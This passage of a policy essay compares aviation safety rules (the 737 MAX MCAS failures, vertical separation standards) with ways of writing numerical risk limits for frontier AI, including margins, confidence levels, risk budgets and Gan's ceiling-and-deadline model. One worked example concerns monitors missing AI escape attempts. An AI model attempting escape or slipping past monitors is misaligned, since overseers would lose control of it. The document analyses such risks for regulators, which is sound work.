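The guidance took longer to change. In 2014, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make sure manufacturers justify their assumptions and data when they use new technology. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that can't confirm an assumption on which the result depends should build in extra caution or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong.

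### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery was wrong, but with the 737 MAX the more important mistake came earlier, when the company classified the severity of a failure. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds.

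Under that classification, the guideline allowed unintended activations up to about once in 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. The ban on catastrophic single failures also did not apply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one false reading could activate it. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it would have had to change this design even if the sensor was extremely reliable.

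Boeing tested how pilots would respond in a simulator but did not reproduce the other warnings that a faulty sensor would trigger. On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew lost control and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people. The software had followed its requirements, so more careful programming would not have prevented the accident.

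After the crash, FAA engineers estimated the danger to the rest of the fleet using the agency's method for aircraft already in service, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In simplified form, the calculation is

expected accidents = future flight-hours × failures per hour × chance that a failure causes an accident.

In December 2018, the FAA calculated that without a correction, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The agency had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the failure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other regulators had done so. A committee of the US House of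 Representatives made the FAA's analysis public in December 2019.

The forecast assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew 100,000 hours, 15 accidents would be a rate of about 31 per billion flight-hours, far above the guideline for a catastrophic failure. The risk looked much smaller over a few months because few of the aircraft were in service yet. With about 300 aircraft flying ten hours a day, the chance of another accident would have been about 0.3% a month, or about 1.2% over the 19 weeks between the two crashes.

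A cap of 1% a month would therefore have let the 737 MAX keep flying under the FAA's own forecast. An assessor who thought the forecast was ten times too low would have estimated the risk at about 3% a month and grounded the plane. There was already some reason to believe the higher estimate. The Lion Air aircraft had the same malfunction on the flight before the crash, and that crew recovered, so one of the two flights then known to have had the problem ended in a crash. If crews failed only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be about 2%. Two flights are a very small sample, and investigators knew about the first because of the second, but this was still evidence against assuming that pilots would nearly always cope.

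The decision also shows that feedback is useful only if regulators act on it. The FAA knew the cause of a fatal accident and had a calculation that predicted more accidents, but it judged that the instructions to pilots would reduce the risk enough in the meantime. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document certain failures more clearly, including how quickly pilots would respond to them. The 2024 guidance implements that requirement.

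### Keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart

Air traffic authorities use another very low risk threshold to decide how far apart aircraft must fly vertically. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, controllers used to keep them 2,000 feet apart because altimeters are less accurate at high altitudes. Better instruments allowed authorities to reduce this to 1,000 feet, starting over the North Atlantic in 1997. This made room for more flights at the most fuel-efficient altitudes.

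The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, set a "target level of safety" for the change. Errors in how accurately aircraft hold their height should cause no more than 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours. When the calculation also includes mistakes by pilots and controllers, the usual target is 5 per billion. Planners estimate the risk from height-keeping errors with a collision model, whose main terms are

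accident rate = passings per flight-hour × chance of sideways overlap × chance of vertical overlap.

A passing is an encounter between two aircraft on the same route at neighboring heights. The original calculation assumed 2.5 head-on passings per flight-hour and a 5.8% chance that the aircraft would be close enough sideways to collide. To meet the target, the chance that two aircraft supposedly 1,000 feet apart were actually at the same height had to be at most 1.7 in 100 million:

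2.5 × 0.058 × 0.000000017 = 2.5 per billion flight-hours.

An authority must show that its airspace is expected to meet the target before it introduces the smaller separation, so at this stage the target works much like a limit. Afterwards, monitoring agencies keep checking the inputs to the risk estimate. Ground stations measure the true heights of passing aircraft, and controllers report aircraft that stray far from their assigned heights. If one airline's altimeters read wrongly, its aircraft can be repaired before they come close to a collision.

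Monitoring also helps because the assumptions can go out of date. Satellite navigation keeps aircraft closer to the center of their routes, which makes a collision more likely if one is at the wrong height. In the model, making typical sideways errors six times smaller would raise the chance of sideways overlap from 5.8% to about 34% and the accident rate almost sixfold. Pilots on many ocean routes can reduce this risk by flying slightly to the right of the center line.

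The chance that two aircraft have drifted to the same height is still too small to measure directly. Analysts fit a curve to the many small height errors they observe and use it to estimate how often very large ones occur. Different curves fitted to the same data could give considerably different estimates. The curve also captures little of the risk that a controller assigns the wrong height, so analysts use reports of such mistakes to estimate that risk separately.

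In some regions, the estimated total risk has exceeded the target after the smaller separation came into use. Authorities have generally looked for the cause, such as poor communication when one control center hands an aircraft over to another, rather than going back to 2,000 feet. The target therefore works more like a goal than a limit once the system is operating.

### What experience can correct

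How quickly flying exposes a bad estimate depends on how rare the failure is supposed to be. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 3 million hours a year.

| Estimated rate per flight-hour | Events a year if the estimate is right | Events a year if the true rate is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 30 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.003 | 0.3 |

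If the estimate was 1 in 10 million, as for the 787 battery, an error this large would become obvious within months. For a catastrophic failure estimated at one in a billion, the first event would come after about three years on average, and it could kill everyone on board. Waiting for a failure is therefore not a safe way to check the estimate, even with a large fleet.

As with nuclear reactors, experience is more useful for checking the estimates behind the calculated probability of catastrophe than for checking the probability itself. If a catastrophe requires two failures, airlines can count how often each happens alone and repair the aircraft before the other follows. They can also count false sensor readings and see how often crews respond correctly. When engineers discover that an estimate is wrong, they can recalculate the risk for every aircraft of that type.

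The accident record of all airliners provides a broader check. If airliners flew 80 million hours in a year and each aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions exactly at the guideline, system failures would cause about eight disasters that year. Actual accidents of this kind are much rarer, which suggests that most failure conditions are well below the guideline or that aircraft have fewer than 100 of them. The total can't show which individual estimates are too low, and the 737 MAX crashes happened despite a good average.

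For new systems with little data, the FAA has manufacturers start with extra caution and relax it as evidence builds up. An airline might have to inspect a new part every 500 hours, for example, until thousands of inspections showed that a longer interval was safe.

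## Ways to write a limit when the estimate is uncertain

A regulator that compares an uncertain estimate with a limit can mistakenly allow a dangerous activity or stop a safe one. As Koessler and colleagues point out, either mistake can come from a wrong estimate or from a limit set in the wrong place. No wording of the rule prevents both mistakes, but the wording affects which is more common.

### What each mistake costs

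Suppose a month's delay costs society $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Delay is then worthwhile if the monthly risk is above 1%, but the regulator doesn't know whether a company's true monthly risk is 0.3% or 3%. The table gives the expected cost of each decision.

| Decision | True risk is 0.3% | True risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the month's training | $3 billion | $30 billion |
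| Stop it | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Stopping the safe company wastes $7 billion, and allowing the dangerous one wastes $20 billion. If *q* is the probability that the true risk is 3%, stopping is better when

*q* × 20 > (1 − *q*) × 7, or *q* > 7/27 = 26%.

The regulator should therefore sometimes stop a company that it thinks is probably safe. In effect, the company has to show that it is at least 74% likely to be the safe kind. At *q* = 26% the mean risk is exactly 1%, so a 1% limit on the mean would lead to the same decision.

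Who bears the burden of proof depends on how much a catastrophe would cost. If it would cost $2 trillion, the regulator should allow the training only if the company is at least 93% likely to be safe. If it would cost $500 billion, the regulator should allow the training unless the dangerous case is more than 63% likely, so the burden falls on whoever wants to stop it. Above about $3.3 trillion, even a company with a known risk of 0.3% should stop. Human extinction would surely cost more than that, so a cap as high as 1% makes sense only if delay is also very dangerous, for example because a less careful rival would take the lead.

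### A margin below the tolerated risk

The simplest way to guard against underestimating a risk is to require an estimate well below the level society will tolerate. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to include such a safety margin, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of the model's capabilities, and users getting around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers often leave the margin out.

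Suppose society tolerates 1% a month, and the regulator thinks these three problems could raise the risk by factors of 2, 2 and 2.5. Multiplying them gives a margin of 10, so the estimate would have to be below 0.1%. But three unrelated problems are unlikely to be at their worst together. If each factor is the 95th percentile of a separate lognormal error, the logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

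margin = exp(√(ln²2 + ln²2 + ln²2.5)) = 3.8.

The estimate then only has to be below 0.26%. This calculation assumes that each error is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it, which is wrong for improvements made after the assessment. Counting the factor of 2 for those improvements in full raises the margin to 6.3 and lowers the highest acceptable estimate to 0.16%.

Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse. They cite the Dutch nuclear rule, which lowers the tolerated frequency of an accident a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. It tolerates an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, one with 100 deaths once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years.

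A fixed margin gives the same allowance to a company whose risk is well understood and one whose risk estimate is mostly guesswork. An assessor who knows that the regulator will divide the limit by five may also cancel out the margin by leaving pessimistic possibilities out of her estimate. If she includes them, the rule counts them twice.

### A required confidence level

A regulator can instead require the assessor to be, say, 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, which is the same as applying the limit to the 95th percentile of her estimate. The required margin then grows with her uncertainty. The next table compares this rule with a fixed margin of five, again for a tolerated risk of 1% a month and a lognormal estimate.

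| Error factor | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% if the median is 0.2% (fixed margin) | Highest median allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 22% | 0.03% |

The fixed margin is needlessly strict for the well-understood company in the top row and too lenient for the one in the bottom row, whose mean risk is about 1.7%.

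The loss table also shows which confidence level is reasonable when the regulator is choosing between a safe and a dangerous case:

required confidence = cost of wrongly allowing / (cost of wrongly allowing + cost of wrongly stopping).

If wrongly allowing the activity costs $20 billion and wrongly stopping it costs $7 billion, the required confidence is 74%. A 95% requirement is right if wrongly allowing the activity costs 19 times as much as wrongly stopping it, and a 99% requirement is right if it costs 99 times as much. Regulators tend to choose 95% because it is the convention in statistics, which is not a good reason to use it here.

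When knowledge is poor, it may be that no company can pass. A company with an error factor of 30 would need a median estimate of 0.03%, and it would argue with the regulator about how uncertain the estimate is instead of about the risk itself. The rule must also specify which uncertainty the confidence level covers. The 95% requirement for the nuclear waste repository in New Mexico covered only the sampling error in the mean, so it didn't protect against a bad model.

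### A calculation method fixed by law

If a legislature prescribes how to calculate the risk as well as the limit, disagreements like the one over the European ammonia installation need not affect whether a site meets the limit. Dutch rules for sites that handle hazardous substances do this, so two consultants who describe a site the same way should get the same figure.

An AI regulator could do the same for the two assessors in the earlier example, who disagreed only about whether monitors would miss 5% or 50% of escape attempts. If the official handbook sets the miss rate at 10%, both must report a risk of 0.6%, and the company passes a 1% limit. At 20%, both must report 1.2%, and the company fails.

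The assessors still disagree, but the handbook applies one answer to every company, so if that answer is wrong, every verdict is wrong in the same direction. Companies will also spend money on whatever the formula rewards. If the handbook assumes a 10% miss rate for any company with a monitoring system, a company gains nothing under the formula by improving its system, even if the present one misses half of all attempts and the company's real risk is 3%.

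Like the earthquake rule that compared new reactors with existing ones, a prescribed method is more useful for ranking similar sites than for measuring their risk. It also works better when the technology changes slowly enough for officials to correct the handbook, and a handbook for frontier AI could be out of date before it was published.

### A budget for the whole period

A cumulative risk budget limits the total risk over a period and lets the company decide when to take that risk. The AI Futures Project's target of 40% total risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 for each of three companies. A company with a steady monthly risk of 1% would use up its share in 17 months.

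If assessors' estimates range from 0.3% to 3% a month, the budget lasts 57 months at the lower estimate and less than six at the higher. The company could start under either estimate, but the date it must stop would differ. That leaves time for tests to show which estimate is right, whereas a monthly limit of 1% would force a decision at once. If the higher estimate is correct, though, those six months carry a 16% chance of catastrophe.

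A budget can also cover several dangers. US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risk from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a risk of 70 in a million from debris and 5 in a million each from gas and blast would pass the new rule. It would have failed the old one because of the debris, even though its total of 80 is below the 90 that the old limits allowed together.

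AI risks are harder to add up. Ziosi and colleagues note that financial losses, deaths and rights violations have no obvious common unit, and that companies mostly judge each risk separately. It is therefore unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable.

A company that reaches the last month with 0.10 left in its budget could use it all on one very dangerous training run, so the rule also needs a monthly limit. Revised estimates cause another problem. Suppose a company has run for a year at an estimated 0.3% a month, using 0.036 of its 0.17 budget, and new evidence then raises the estimate to 3%. If the regulator applies the new rate only to future months, the company has more than four months left. If it also corrects the past year, the company has already used 0.36, about twice its budget. Past risk can't be undone, so only future risk should matter for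 deciding whether to continue. But a regulator that never corrects the past rewards companies for getting low estimates early.

### Capability thresholds in place of risk

The main attraction of capability thresholds is that two assessors who disagree tenfold about the probability of catastrophe may still agree on whether a model passed a test. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm to work out which level of capability would exceed that risk. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on the capability threshold. The computing power used in training is an even rougher guide to risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need closer examination, as the EU does with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

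Suppose a government will accept at most a 5% yearly chance that a model enables a biological attack. Analysts think ten groups a year would attempt one, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI. A model that scores below a certain mark on a biology test raises each group's chance to 0.3%, and a model that scores above the mark raises it to 2%. The added risk is then about 2% a year below the mark and 19% above it, so the mark is a reasonable threshold.

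But if the number of groups rises from 10 to 50, a model below the mark adds about 10% a year, twice the acceptable amount, even though its test score hasn't changed. A capability threshold depends on facts about the outside world, such as who wants to cause harm and how well society can defend itself, and it goes out of date when those facts change. The assessors' tenfold disagreement can also return when officials decide where to put the mark, but they can have that argument before a particular company's training run depends on it.

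Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it was to do so. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict. Ziosi and colleagues add that when a threshold isn't tied to a specific harm, it is hard to say how strong the safeguards should be. In the company frameworks published in 2025, crossing one of Meta's thresholds could lead the company not to release a model or to stop developing it, while crossing one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's triggered particular safeguards.

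### When the estimate jumps tenfold

Suppose a company receives a two-year license under a 1% monthly limit, based on an estimate of 0.3%. Six months later, a better method gives 3%. Whether the company still meets the limit depends on which estimate the license refers to.

If the license refers to the estimation method in force when the regulator granted it, the company may continue for another 18 months. The risk of catastrophe over that time is 42% if the new estimate is right, compared with the 5% the regulator thought it was accepting. If the license refers to the best current estimate, the company has to stop immediately, even if the new method turns out to contain a mistake. A compromise would give the regulator a month to check the new method. If the company keeps running during that month, the chance of catastrophe is 3% under the new estimate, so the regulator would need a strong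 reason not to suspend the training first.

A jump this large also suggests that the assessor was overconfident. If she had given her original median of 0.3% an error factor of 3, she would have put the chance of a true rate of 3% or more at about 1 in 3,500, and overconfidence is a much more likely explanation than an event that rare. Her new estimate should have a wider range, and the regulator should recheck other companies that she assessed in the same way.

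A revision clause specifies who may change the number or the method, and when. It lets officials correct a rule they know to be wrong, but companies will press them to use it whenever the rule is about to stop an activity. Raising the limit from 1% to 5%, or defining catastrophe more narrowly, could allow the activity without making it any safer. One remedy is to let the regulator tighten the rule immediately but loosen it only after a delay and a public explanation. This favors caution, so it suits cases where wrongly allowing the activity does much more harm than wrongly stopping it.

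A limit on added risk can loosen without anyone deciding to change it. Many AI developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If the limit lets each model be 25% riskier than the one before, the eleventh can be more than ten times as risky as the original baseline. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a "boiling frog", because the total can rise without any single step looking alarming.

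### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A limit on risk can also conflict with a promise not to delay development for too long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that makes both promises. The risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and the deadline limits how late any level of AI capability may arrive. The deadline represents the lead over a rival.

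An AI company in the model divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × exp(−safety knowledge).

At a given capability and pace of development, the hazard halves each time knowledge grows by ln 2, or about 0.69. The unknown is how much knowledge a month of safety research adds.

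In the paper's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 months longer. Just running the final model without any safety knowledge would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.049 for three companies together. The companies therefore need at least ln 57, or 4.05, of knowledge. If they put all their computing power into safety research, Gan's central assumption about productivity gives them 0.236 a month, so they need at least 17.2 months. They have 30. If productivity is *a* times the central value, they can meet the deadline only if

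17.2 / *a* ≤ 30, so *a* ≥ 0.57.

Below 0.57, no rule can keep both promises. This minimum is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

Gan also describes a policy that works from 0.69 upward. For the first year, companies put everything into safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, so at the end of that year they can follow the original development path with 12.5% of their computing power instead of 50%, and keep using the rest for safety. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results leave open whether any rule can keep both promises. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the central value, a different version of the policy reduces customers' loss to 4.1%.

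If the regulator insists on the ceiling alone, the uncertainty affects how long companies are delayed. In the simulations, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling is a year late if productivity matches the central estimate, 25 months late if it is half that, and 52 months late if it is a quarter. With fixed shares of computing power, the dates stay the same and the risk varies instead. If safety research achieves nothing, the shares in Gan's example raise the total risk by 5.4 percentage points, because companies spend longer running dangerous models.

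The ceiling guarantees surprisingly little about total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives

1 − exp(−0.0492 × 30) = 77%,

slightly more than the 75% the scenario assumes with no regulation at all. The simulated risk under the policy of learning first is much lower, 8% at a productivity of 0.69 and 2% at the central value, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. Those figures depend on companies following that path. A company could obey the ceiling while staying close to it throughout. Gan notes that a cumulative budget would bound the total directly, though it would still have to fit within the deadline.

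A monthly ceiling can also rule out a policy that a budget would allow. In the scenario, companies could begin with a 12-month pause, during which they move their research computing power to safety, and then follow the original path with the usual amount of safety research. This would cut the total risk from 75% to 15%, well within a 40% budget, but the monthly risk would still exceed the ceiling in the last stages of development.

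The scenario's numbers are judgments, most of them taken from the AI Futures Project's example or chosen for illustration. The central productivity is the value at which a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, and nobody has measured it. Gan also assumes that safety lessons from early models fully protect later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy works only if productivity is above the central value.

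The model assumes the regulator can observe the hazard, which leaves out disagreement between assessors. Under Gan's formula, with the ceiling unchanged, hazards ten times as high would raise the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.90, and hazards one-tenth as high would lower it to 0.25. Two assessors who fully agree about safety research could therefore still disagree about whether a government can keep its promises.

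*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that when a second country keeps racing, a monthly ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's. The world's risk rises because the ceiling slows the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors only partly match its slowdown.

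Another option is to limit the speed of development and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. According to Gan's summary, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows how society will learn about a technology's dangers. This is an argument for building revision into a rule from the start, though assessors would still have to judge whether the evidence justified going faster.

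### Judgment without a fixed number

A regulator could also set no numerical limit and decide each case on its merits. There is a good case for this when estimates differ by a factor of ten, because the choice of formula for pooling them may then affect the verdict more than the evidence does. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. An official can also weigh the assessors' reasons, which no pooling formula does.

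A company also has less reason to argue an estimate down from 1.1% to 0.9% when an official uses judgment, because the official can treat the two figures as practically the same.

Without a number fixed in advance, an official can find any estimate acceptable. Competing companies can't easily tell whether the regulator is treating them equally, and the public can't tell how much risk it has accepted. Calculating the risk doesn't prevent this. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying despite its own forecast of more crashes.

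A milder consequence for a breach, such as a duty to notify the regulator, can combine the two. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the regulator could then have the power to veto the activity. For the assessors who estimate 0.3% and 3%, the higher estimate could be enough to start this process, and an official would then decide whose reasons were better.

This works only if the official sometimes refuses. The regulator should therefore publish every approval above the threshold, along with the estimates and its reasons for discounting the higher ones. If it gave approval every month for a year with a pooled estimate of 3% per month, anyone could work out that it had accepted an estimated 30% chance of catastrophe that year.
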